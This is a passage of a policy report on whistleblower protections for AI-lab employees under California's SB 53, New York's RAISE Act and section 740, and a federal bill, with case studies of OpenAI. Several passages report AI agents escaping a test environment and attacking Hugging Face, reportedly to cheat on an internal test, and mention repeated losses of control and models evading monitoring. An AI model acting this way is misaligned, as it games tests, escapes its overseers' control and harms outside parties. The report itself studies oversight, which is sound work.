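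Smaller frontier developers do not have to publish a framework, but they must publish short transparency reports, report critical safety incidents, and avoid making false statements about catastrophic risk. However, SB 53 authorises penalties only against large developers. Section 1102.5 would protect an employee of a smaller company who reported a false statement, but the attorney general would need another law to seek a penalty.

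### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to add to SB 53. The company had opposed SB 1047 exactly two years earlier and had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web, it was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law.

In a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked that developers monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, before release. It defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

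The request followed the Hugging Face hack in July. The two OpenAI models involved were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal test (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death, bodily injury, or harm on a catastrophic scale. A model's deception of its developer to evade controls can also be reportable, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

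SB 1047 might have covered the hack. Its definition of an incident included a model doing something no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The original RAISE Act had a similar definition. In SB 53, lawmakers limited some kinds of incident to those that hurt someone, again to address opponents' concerns. New York then adopted California's definition.

Neither of OpenAI's proposals concerned whistleblowers, but a duty to monitor models would have helped employees indirectly. If a company failed to monitor a model during training, any employee could have reported the failure under section 1102.5, even if the model had not yet done anything wrong.

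#### What critics said

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could create a "moat" around established companies because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology, though he accepted that the safeguards might be necessary. OpenAI had told Newsom a year earlier that early-stage companies often could not absorb such costs. SB 53's most demanding rules apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can presumably afford to monitor their own models, so the objection would have more force if California extended the duties to small companies.

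Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed during the campaign for SB 53, welcomed the specific request. He said the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers, so it helped to hear it from OpenAI. But he found the company's claim to support SB 53 "a little funny" given its earlier behaviour.

He also mocked its talk of "reverse federalism", the idea that states should pass compatible laws that eventually become a national standard. "Seems kinda like normal federalism to me," he wrote. OpenAI's position had changed considerably since 2024, when Jason Kwon argued that California should leave frontier models to the federal government.

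Miles Brundage was harsher about the industry as a whole, pointing out in the Guardian that some companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year before. "You can’t complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails," he wrote. His complaint is fair and gives reason to distrust the companies' motives, but not to reject the proposal, because a duty to monitor models would bind OpenAI even if its request for one was insincere.

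OpenAI went further by supporting four other California bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. One would create a framework for independent safety assessments, and another would set standards for AI auditors. These bills address the gap lawmakers left when they removed audits from SB 53.

#### What became of the request

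OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and neither Newsom's office nor Wiener's spokesperson answered Politico's questions about it. Newsom's deadline for signing the year's bills passed on 30 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), and there is no sign that lawmakers amended SB 53 before then. In August, OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models during training if the law did not require it.

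## The employee section removed from New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act, as Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced it in March 2025, would have protected employees who reported serious dangers. The legislature removed that protection before passing the bill in June. Bores said New York's labor law already provided most of the same protection. He was largely right about people employed by AI companies in New York, but the existing law leaves out some of the outside testers the bill would have protected, and it probably does little for the many AI researchers who work in California.

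### What section 1422 would have done

SB 1047 inspired the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *The RAISE Act*. Bores introduced the act about a week after Senator Scott Wiener put whistleblower protections into SB 53. Section 1422, the employee section, has the same wording in the Assembly bill of 5 March and the Senate bill that Andrew Gounardes introduced on 27 March.

Under the March text from the New York State Senate, a large developer could not stop an employee from telling the company or the attorney general about a danger, or punish her for doing so or threatening to. She needed reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed an "unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm", but the activities did not have to be illegal.

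Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, with limited human intervention, did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it.

The section protected ordinary employees and corporate officers, whatever their jobs. It also protected contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who helped assess or manage the risk of critical harm. It barred the developer's contractors, as well as the developer, from retaliating, so a testing firm could not have fired one of its own staff for reporting the developer.

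The section's remedies were weak. An employee could ask a court for a temporary or preliminary order, such as one reinstating her while the dispute continued. The attorney general could sue for a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, and the money would go to the employee. The section did not mention lost wages.

Developers had to post a notice of these rights in "well-lighted places" at work, but the section required no equivalent for remote staff. Developers also did not have to set up an anonymous channel for reports inside the company, which SB 1047 would have required.

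Section 1422 also protected only reports about a risk of critical harm. An employee who reported that her company had broken the RAISE Act without creating such a risk would have needed another law to protect her.

### When the section disappeared

In S6953-B, the version that both chambers passed on 12 June 2025, section 1422 is titled "Violations" and sets out penalties. The New York State Senate's text of the bill contains no employee protections. The only remaining mention of employees is in a provision that lets a company redact its safety plan to protect their privacy.

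At least two law firms have misdated the removal. Cooley attributes it to the March 2026 amendment, and Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* says whistleblowers can go to court under the "employment-protection provisions" of the statute Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The bill Hochul signed, S6953-B, had no such provisions, and the New York State Senate's March amendment repealed that text.

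The legislature amended the bill twice before passing it. The Assembly printed its amended versions on 16 May and 9 June, according to Plural Policy. The Senate's came on 3 June and 9 June, according to PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*. The protections were still in the bill on 12 May, when Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) described them, so one of the two amendments removed them.

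Kilpatrick and Cooley were probably both describing the Assembly's first amended version of the bill. Kilpatrick cites that version's number, A6453-A. Cooley describes a law with both the employee section and fines of up to $10 million and $30 million. The bill as introduced had the section but set fines as a percentage of a developer's computing costs, while the bill that passed had the fixed fines but no section. If Cooley was working from a single text, it must have been the version in between.

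If so, the section was removed on 9 June, three days before the vote. The header of the final version from the New York State Senate shows that the Assembly bill was in the Codes Committee by then. California's lawmakers allowed more time, passing SB 53 eight days after narrowing its whistleblower clause.

### Bores's explanation

Bores said his office believed that New York's labor law already covered "most (if not all) of the conduct" in the whistleblower section, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025). MultiState does not say whether anyone had asked him to remove the section.

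He most likely had in mind section 740, New York's general whistleblower statute for private employers. Hochul had signed a major expansion of it on 28 October 2021. Since then, an employee has needed only a reasonable belief that her employer is breaking the law or endangering the public to be protected (Caffera, *New York expands protections for whistleblowers*, 2021). Hochul said at the time that the change would let employees speak out about "dangerous or illegal business practices" (quoted in Lieff Cabraser, *New York governor signs legislation protecting employees from retaliation*, 2021).

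The table compares the removed section with section 740, whose text is in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, and with section 1107.1, SB 53's whistleblower clause.

| | Section 1422, as introduced | Section 740 | Section 1107.1 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees and corporate officers; contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical harm | Current and former employees; individual contractors who are not employers themselves | Covered employees |
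| Which dangers | An unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
| Violations of law | Not mentioned | Any law, rule or regulation | SB 53 |
| To whom | The developer; the attorney general | A supervisor; any public body | Attorney general; a federal authority; a person with authority over the employee; a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem |
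| Must she tell the employer first? | No | Yes, before going to a public body, with five exceptions | No |
| Ban on silencing employees | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, including by contract |
| Anonymous internal channel | No | No | Yes, at large developers |
| Money she may recover | Up to $10,000 | Lost pay and benefits; legal fees; up to $10,000; punitive damages | Legal fees; damages not mentioned |

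#### Where section 740 is broader

Section 740 protects an employee's report "whether or not within the scope" of her job duties. An accountant at an AI company in New York who finds alarming test results is therefore protected if she reports them, even if they reveal no violation, while an accountant at one in California is not.

Section 740 also does not require the danger to threaten a particular number of people, whereas section 1422 would not have covered an employee who foresaw 99 deaths. Section 740 might cover the danger from a chatbot that drives vulnerable users to harm themselves one at a time, although a court would have to decide whether that danger was "specific" enough.

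An employee can report to almost any part of government, including federal, state and local agencies, the police and the courts. The list expressly includes members of Congress and their staff, whereas SB 53 leaves unclear whether reports to them are covered.

The definition of "employee" includes former employees. A researcher who resigns in March and contacts an agency in May is protected, at least against attempts to penalise her or damage her later career. If her old company cancelled her vested equity because of the report, she could argue that this was a penalty and ask for the lost "remuneration". Neither section 1422 nor SB 53 mentions people who have left.

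The remedies are also much better than those Bores first proposed. An employee has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. The court can reinstate her or award future pay instead, and can add punitive damages if the company acted maliciously.

#### What New York lost

Bores's claim was about conduct, and most conduct that would create a risk of 100 deaths is also a substantial danger to public safety. But a model that could steal a billion dollars without hurting anyone might have posed a risk of critical harm under section 1422. The dangers covered by section 740 are to health or safety, so an employee who reported it would need to show that her company was breaking some law.

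The larger losses are in who is protected. Section 740 requires "wages or other remuneration", so it leaves out the unpaid advisers whom section 1422 would have protected. It also protects only reports about an activity of the employer. Suppose an employee of a testing firm reports that a client's model can help someone make a nerve agent. The dangerous activity is the AI developer's, so if the testing firm fires her to keep its client happy, it can argue that she reported another company's conduct, a situation that section 1422 addressed.

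Section 740 also forbids retaliation but not agreements that silence people. A company that sued a former employee for breaking a confidentiality agreement might be retaliating against her, but she would have to persuade a court that it was. Section 1422 barred developers from preventing reports. It did not mention contracts, but a confidentiality agreement is the most obvious way to prevent a report.

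Under the removed section, employees would also have seen a notice about AI. Section 740 requires every employer to post a notice, and Columbia University's reproduces the statute's wording. An engineer who read it would learn that she could report a danger to public health, but she might not connect that with a model's test results.

Employees would have kept all of section 740's advantages if section 1422 had stayed in the act, because section 1422 expressly preserved their rights under other laws. Two overlapping laws might have confused some employees, but the overlap is stronger evidence that the removal did limited damage than that it was a good idea.

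### Telling the employer first

The main drawback of section 740 is that an employee usually loses her protection if she goes straight to the government. She must first make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. Section 1422 had no such rule, and neither does SB 53.

She can skip this step in any of five situations:

- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety
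- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or some other concealment
- the activity could reasonably be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor
- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm to her or someone else
- she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows about the problem and will not correct it

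The last exception should help many AI employees, because managers generally know when they have decided to release a model early. But an employee has to judge whether an exception applies before she reports, and a court may later disagree. For example, if a model will become dangerous only when the company releases it in three months, the danger may be serious but not imminent.

The rule also makes it harder to stay anonymous. Section 740 does not say that an employee must give her name, so an unsigned note to a supervisor might be enough, but she would later have to prove she sent it. SB 53's anonymous internal channel handles this better.

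There is a reasonable case for telling the company first, because it can often fix a problem faster than an agency can understand it. SB 53's sponsors also thought employees should normally start there. But section 740 makes employees use an internal process and doesn't require companies to provide a good one.

#### A bill to repair section 740

In April 2025, while the RAISE Act still had its employee section, Gounardes co-sponsored a separate bill to strengthen section 740. That section currently gives a company a defence if it acted for reasons other than the employee's report, and does not require especially strong proof of this. The New York State Senate's bill, *An act to amend the labor law and the civil service law* (2025), would have let an employee establish a violation by showing that her report was one motivating factor in the company's action. It would also have let her recover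 damages for emotional distress.

Section 740 defines a "supervisor" as either someone who directs the employee's work or a manager with authority to correct a *violation of law*. The head of an AI safety team who could fix a lawful danger, but does not manage the employee, might not qualify. The bill would have corrected this smaller problem by adding dangerous activity to the definition.

None of these changes appears in the version of section 740 that FindLaw marks as current on 1 January 2026. The bill shows that one of the RAISE Act's two sponsors thought New York's general law needed amending, which is compatible with Bores's narrower claim that the law already covered the conduct.

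### The four cases in New York

Suppose the four people whose cases tested SB 53 work in New York, after the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

The evaluator whose company lies about its test results is well protected. Because the RAISE Act bans false statements, she can report a violation as well as a danger. She could go to the new office in the Department of Financial Services, the attorney general or a member of Congress. She should tell her supervisor first, unless she reasonably believes that he already knows the announcement is false and will not correct it. If the company fires her, she can sue for her lost pay, which SB 53 does not clearly allow.

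A self-employed contractor who discovers that a model gives expert help with biological weapons is better protected in New York than in California. Section 740 covers "natural persons" who work as independent contractors and are not themselves employers, so it might not cover her if she has hired an assistant. If she works for a testing firm, she faces the problem that the danger comes from the firm's client rather than the firm.

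The engineer who sees managers skip a safety review can be protected even if she does not work in safety. If the company promised the review in its published framework, skipping it breaks the law. If it made no such promise, she must reasonably believe that the release poses a substantial and specific danger, which is difficult when nobody has finished testing the model. She may also refuse to work on a release she reasonably believes is dangerous, and section 740 does not require her to notify anyone first. In California, she would rely on section 1102.5, a general law that protects a refusal only if taking part would break the law.

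The researcher who sends evidence to an independent testing organisation is still unprotected, because the organisation, like a newspaper, is neither a supervisor nor a public body. If she has also told an agency, the company can argue that it fired her for the unprotected disclosure. This would be easier than in California, where SB 53 would require clear and convincing evidence.

### Staff who work in California

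Section 740 does not say whether it protects people who work outside New York. Its only geographical rule lets an employee sue in the county where the retaliation happened, where she lives, or where her employer has its principal place of business. For a researcher who lives and works in San Francisco for a San Francisco company, all three are in California. She would probably struggle to persuade a court that New York's law applied to her, even if New Yorkers used the model she was worried about.

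A researcher who works remotely from Brooklyn for the same company has a much stronger case, as does anyone at its New York office. From 2027, large developers will have to give the state the addresses of all their New York offices, so officials will at least know which companies have staff there.

Section 1422 might have protected employees outside New York, because it bound large developers without saying where they or their employees had to be. An employee in California could have argued that it covered her. But courts are often reluctant to apply one state's employment law to a job in another, so relying on that argument would have been risky.

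The strongest objection to Bores's explanation is that existing New York law may cover the relevant conduct, but most of the people likely to see that conduct work outside New York. MultiState noted in January 2026 that California, where most of the major developers are, had kept its whistleblower protections. But when New York removed its own in June 2025, SB 53 was still in the California legislature, and Newsom had vetoed its predecessor.

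New York's new duties may still indirectly help employees in California. For example, an engineer in San Francisco might learn that her company had missed New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident. California's section 1102.5 protects employees who report violations of law, but a court might have to decide whether this includes violations of another state's law.

### What the negotiations with Hochul did for employees

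New York had a chance to restore the protections in December 2025, when Hochul negotiated with the legislature. She had proposed what City & State (2025) called a complete rewrite, based on California's law. During the talks, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) noted that California's law "creates whistleblower protections".

Legislative leaders initially could not accept her draft and eventually strengthened it, according to City & State. The resulting amendment copies much of California's law but omits its whistleblower clause. California had put that clause in its Labor Code, separate from the publishing duties, which may have made it easier to omit. Neither account says whether anyone in the negotiations asked for the clause.

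Section 740 already protects more people and more kinds of report than California's clause does, so copying that clause would have had a limited benefit. But it would have given New York employees the main things section 740 lacks: an internal channel for anonymous reports, a ban on contracts that silence them and a heavier burden of proof for the company.

The amendment does copy California's rule on lost equity, in a separate section titled "Loss of equity". Despite its title, the section protects a departing employee's shares no more than California's rule does.

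Employees may get some use out of another provision, which requires the new state office to set up a way for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident. Because the office is a public body, Section 740 would protect an employee who reported to it, provided she had told her supervisor first or one of the exceptions applied. However, few dangers count as critical safety incidents before they cause harm, and the office is required to review reports from developers but not those from the public.

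### Former employees in the New York campaign

There is little record of former lab employees in the campaign for the RAISE Act. The clearest example is Geoffrey Hinton, a former Google employee who had already endorsed Right to Warn. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* names him as one of the bill's prominent supporters, alongside labor groups, startups and investors. It presents him as an AI expert and does not connect his support with employee protections.

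A group of parents wrote to Hochul about the bill, but there is no known letter from former lab employees like the one Saunders and Kokotajlo sent to Newsom. Some former employees may have signed petitions or spoken to legislators privately, but the available evidence doesn't support crediting them with shaping the RAISE Act or blaming them for failing to save section 1422.

Their arguments had still reached New York. Bores told Transformer that he wrote the bill because AI companies had not lived up to the spirit of their 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House. Saunders and Kokotajlo had argued in 2024 that OpenAI could not be trusted to keep such promises without a law. Bores may have reached this view independently, since he has a master's degree in machine learning and the commitments were public.

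A current OpenAI executive was more visible in the New York fight than any of the company's former staff. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that went on the attack during the December negotiations, according to Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. Another group, backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in the state.

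## Reporting in practice since January 2026

New York's law does not take effect until January 2027, so AI employees can currently use the new rules only in California. As of early December 2026, no lawsuit or complaint under SB 53's whistleblower clause was publicly known. The closest thing to a test came in October, when OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers became public.

### From the company's channel to the attorney general

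Suppose a safety researcher at a large developer thinks a new model can evade the company's monitoring, and her manager disagrees. She can start with the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires the company to run. The company must tell her every month what it is doing about her report, so the channel has to carry messages both ways without revealing who she is.

Greenberg Traurig (2025) notes that the company's quarterly summaries for officers and directors must not go to anyone accused in the report. LawAI thinks employees outside the safety team can most likely use the channel too, but only to report violations of law.

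If the monthly updates don't convince the researcher, she can go to the attorney general. She can also call the attorney general's hotline right away instead of reporting to the company. The attorney general's office is supposed to refer each call to whichever authority can review and investigate it. For a violation of SB 53, that is the attorney general, who alone can sue for the law's civil penalties. For a danger that breaks no law, it is unclear which authority that would be. The Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports, but LawAI finds that it has no clear power to make a company change anything.

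Employees may also go to the attorney general because they do not know what their company has already reported. An employee who hears of a critical safety incident and sees no sign of a report within the 15-day deadline may reasonably suspect a violation. LawAI points out that this gives companies a reason to tell their staff when they have reported an incident, which would prevent some unnecessary calls to the attorney general.

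Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the protections are inadequate as written but that the state could improve them greatly by how it interprets the law. Clarifying who counts as a covered employee would help most, since an employee may otherwise learn whether she qualifies only after the company has fired her.

### What companies tell their staff

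SB 53 does not require companies to publish their reporting policies, so it is hard for employees and outsiders to compare companies' reporting channels.

OpenAI has published its Raising Concerns Policy. It covers more dangers than the statute and requires only good faith, but an employee may not be able to enforce it in court.

The policy also protects the act of raising a concern more clearly than the way an employee raises it. A company can accept that an employee was sincere and still fire her for sharing confidential material, and she may then have trouble proving this was not the real reason.

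### What the public can find out

From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual report on whistleblowers' disclosures. The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing similar summaries of critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Neither was due in the law's first year, and covered employees' reports are exempt from public records requests, so the public doesn't know how many, if any, the attorney general has received.

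The annual report will not establish how well the clause works. It is about reports from *covered* employees, so it may omit a report that an accountant made under section 1102.5 about a broken promise. A low number of reports could mean either that companies are behaving well or that their staff are afraid to report.

An outside watchdog group, the Midas Project, made an early accusation under SB 53 in February 2026. It claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). This was the first model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. SB 53 had made such commitments binding only a month earlier. No penalty over the claim is publicly known.

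### The state's case against OpenAI

California's main action so far concerns the July hack of Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew certain models were dangerous and tested them in an environment they could escape. Hundreds of AI agents then attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

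No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. This is understandable because the hack did not trigger SB 53's duty to report incidents. But the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on a company's breach of another statute, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it. Bonta wants the court to impose penalties and order OpenAI to change its practices.

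The case also shows why the state might need whistleblowers. An employee who worked on the incidents could tell Bonta what was missing from OpenAI's answers. He accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

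She probably would not need SB 53 to do so safely. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and section 1102.5 would protect an employee who gave him evidence of such a violation, even if the hack threatened nobody's life. The outside evaluators who examined the incidents have less protection. LawAI finds that SB 53 does not protect them from retaliation for helping a government investigation.

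Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees, who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He does not present their warning as a confidential report. Insiders can also influence a case by speaking publicly, though the law usually does not protect them when they do.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the beginning of October. On 8 October, the three researchers published a letter they had sent to the company's leadership. OpenAI said the next morning that a thorough investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026).

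OpenAI called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had told him what he had done wrong.

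According to the letter, Balesni had been doing "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models monitorable, and he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Korbak does not deny talking to METR, and Balesni does not deny sharing materials. The dispute is about whether they went beyond what OpenAI allowed, and whether it would have fired someone less critical for the same thing. They may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly because of their views. Outsiders cannot judge this without seeing the policies and the messages.

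#### Would SB 53 apply?

ABC News does not report that anyone has invoked SB 53, and the researchers have made no publicly known claim under it. But they probably still have time to complain to the Labor Commissioner, and a claim in private arbitration might never become public.

Whether the law protects them depends on several facts, most of which are not public.

| Question | What is publicly known |
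|---|---|
| Did their jobs include responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents? | Probably, at least for Korbak and Balesni |
| Did they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53? | Unknown |
| Did they report it to someone on the law's list? | METR is not on the list; whether they also told a manager or an authority is unknown |
| Did that report contribute to their dismissal? | They blame their commitment to safety; OpenAI denies it |
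| Would OpenAI have fired them anyway? | OpenAI would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence |

A critical safety incident can involve a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, so someone whose job is to keep models monitorable is surely helping to manage that risk.

The main obstacle to the researchers' protection is that SB 53 does not cover reports to a private organisation outside the company, such as METR, which had been investigating the hack. If their only relevant disclosures were to METR, the clause probably does not protect them, even if OpenAI treated them badly. Right to Warn had asked for a channel to an independent expert organisation, and its signatories might have had an organisation like METR in mind.

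Their position would be much stronger if they had first told a manager that OpenAI was breaking its published safety framework. That report would have been protected whatever they later said to METR. Their position would be stronger still if they had spoken to Bonta's office, which was investigating the same hack, but there is no public evidence that they did. They wrote their letter about the dismissals, so it cannot be the protected report they were dismissed for making.

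The terms on which OpenAI let them speak to METR would still matter. If Korbak shared only what he was supposed to share, OpenAI would struggle to prove that it would have fired him in any case. If he ignored a clear instruction that OpenAI also enforced against others, the company might be able to prove this even if his concerns were justified.

The researchers fear that how OpenAI has talked about the dismissals has discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. That could weaken SB 53 in practice even if the company broke no law. An employee who sees colleagues lose their jobs after contact with an outsider may not realize that the law protects reports to the attorney general but not to METR.

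### Pressure from Washington

Congress could make much of this irrelevant by preempting, or overriding, state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, but supporters of preemption kept trying.

On 2 December 2025, ten organisations led by the National Whistleblower Center wrote to congressional leaders to oppose any override. Seven individuals also signed Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). They included Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, who had signed Right to Warn, and Todor Markov, another former OpenAI employee. The signatories also included Lawrence Lessig, who had represented the Right to Warn group, and Stuart Russell, who had endorsed its letter.

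The signatories argued that preemption would harm whistleblowers in three ways. It would remove the safety standards that define what employees can report. It would leave employees with a right to report violations of laws that no longer existed. And it would end SB 53's protection for people who report catastrophic risks that break no law.

The second argument matters most for most AI employees. Section 1102.5 does not mention AI, so it would probably survive an override of AI laws. But if SB 53's duties disappeared, an engineer who reported that her company had ignored its safety plan would again be reporting only a violation of company policy. New York's section 740 is also a general employment law, so it would probably still protect reports of dangers.

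In one passage, the signatories overstated what the state laws cover. They cited Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and wrote that no OpenAI employee would have had legal protection to report such concerns externally. They added that state laws aim to fill this gap. SB 53 does not, because a danger that affects users one at a time falls far short of a catastrophic risk.

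Nine days after the letter, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order by itself cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 remains in force.

By October 2026, companies were also starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had laid out, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. If a company breaks a promise in a voluntary framework, employees have a violation to report only if the company also made that promise in the plan SB 53 requires it to publish, or lied about keeping it.

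#### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Some federal lawmakers want to protect AI employees throughout the country. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with support from both parties in May 2025, is broader than SB 53 in most respects:

- It would cover former employees and independent contractors, and employees would not need to work on safety.
- It would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths.
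- It would protect reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal an AI system.
- It would expressly allow reports to members of Congress.
- Whistleblowers could recover twice their lost pay, and companies could not force them into arbitration.

The bill would not require companies to publish safety plans, so it could not replace the rest of SB 53. The signatories of the December letter supported the bill but opposed any deal in which Congress passed it in exchange for overriding state laws.

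Employees would lose important protections in such a deal, but whistleblowers would still have some. A contractor who found that a model could help someone make a nerve agent would be better protected under the federal bill than under SB 53. An accountant who noticed that her company had quietly dropped a security check would probably be worse off, since she might not be able to show that the lapse was dangerous.

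Congress does not appear to have passed the bill. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will be in the House by then. He won the November election to succeed Nancy Pelosi, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*.
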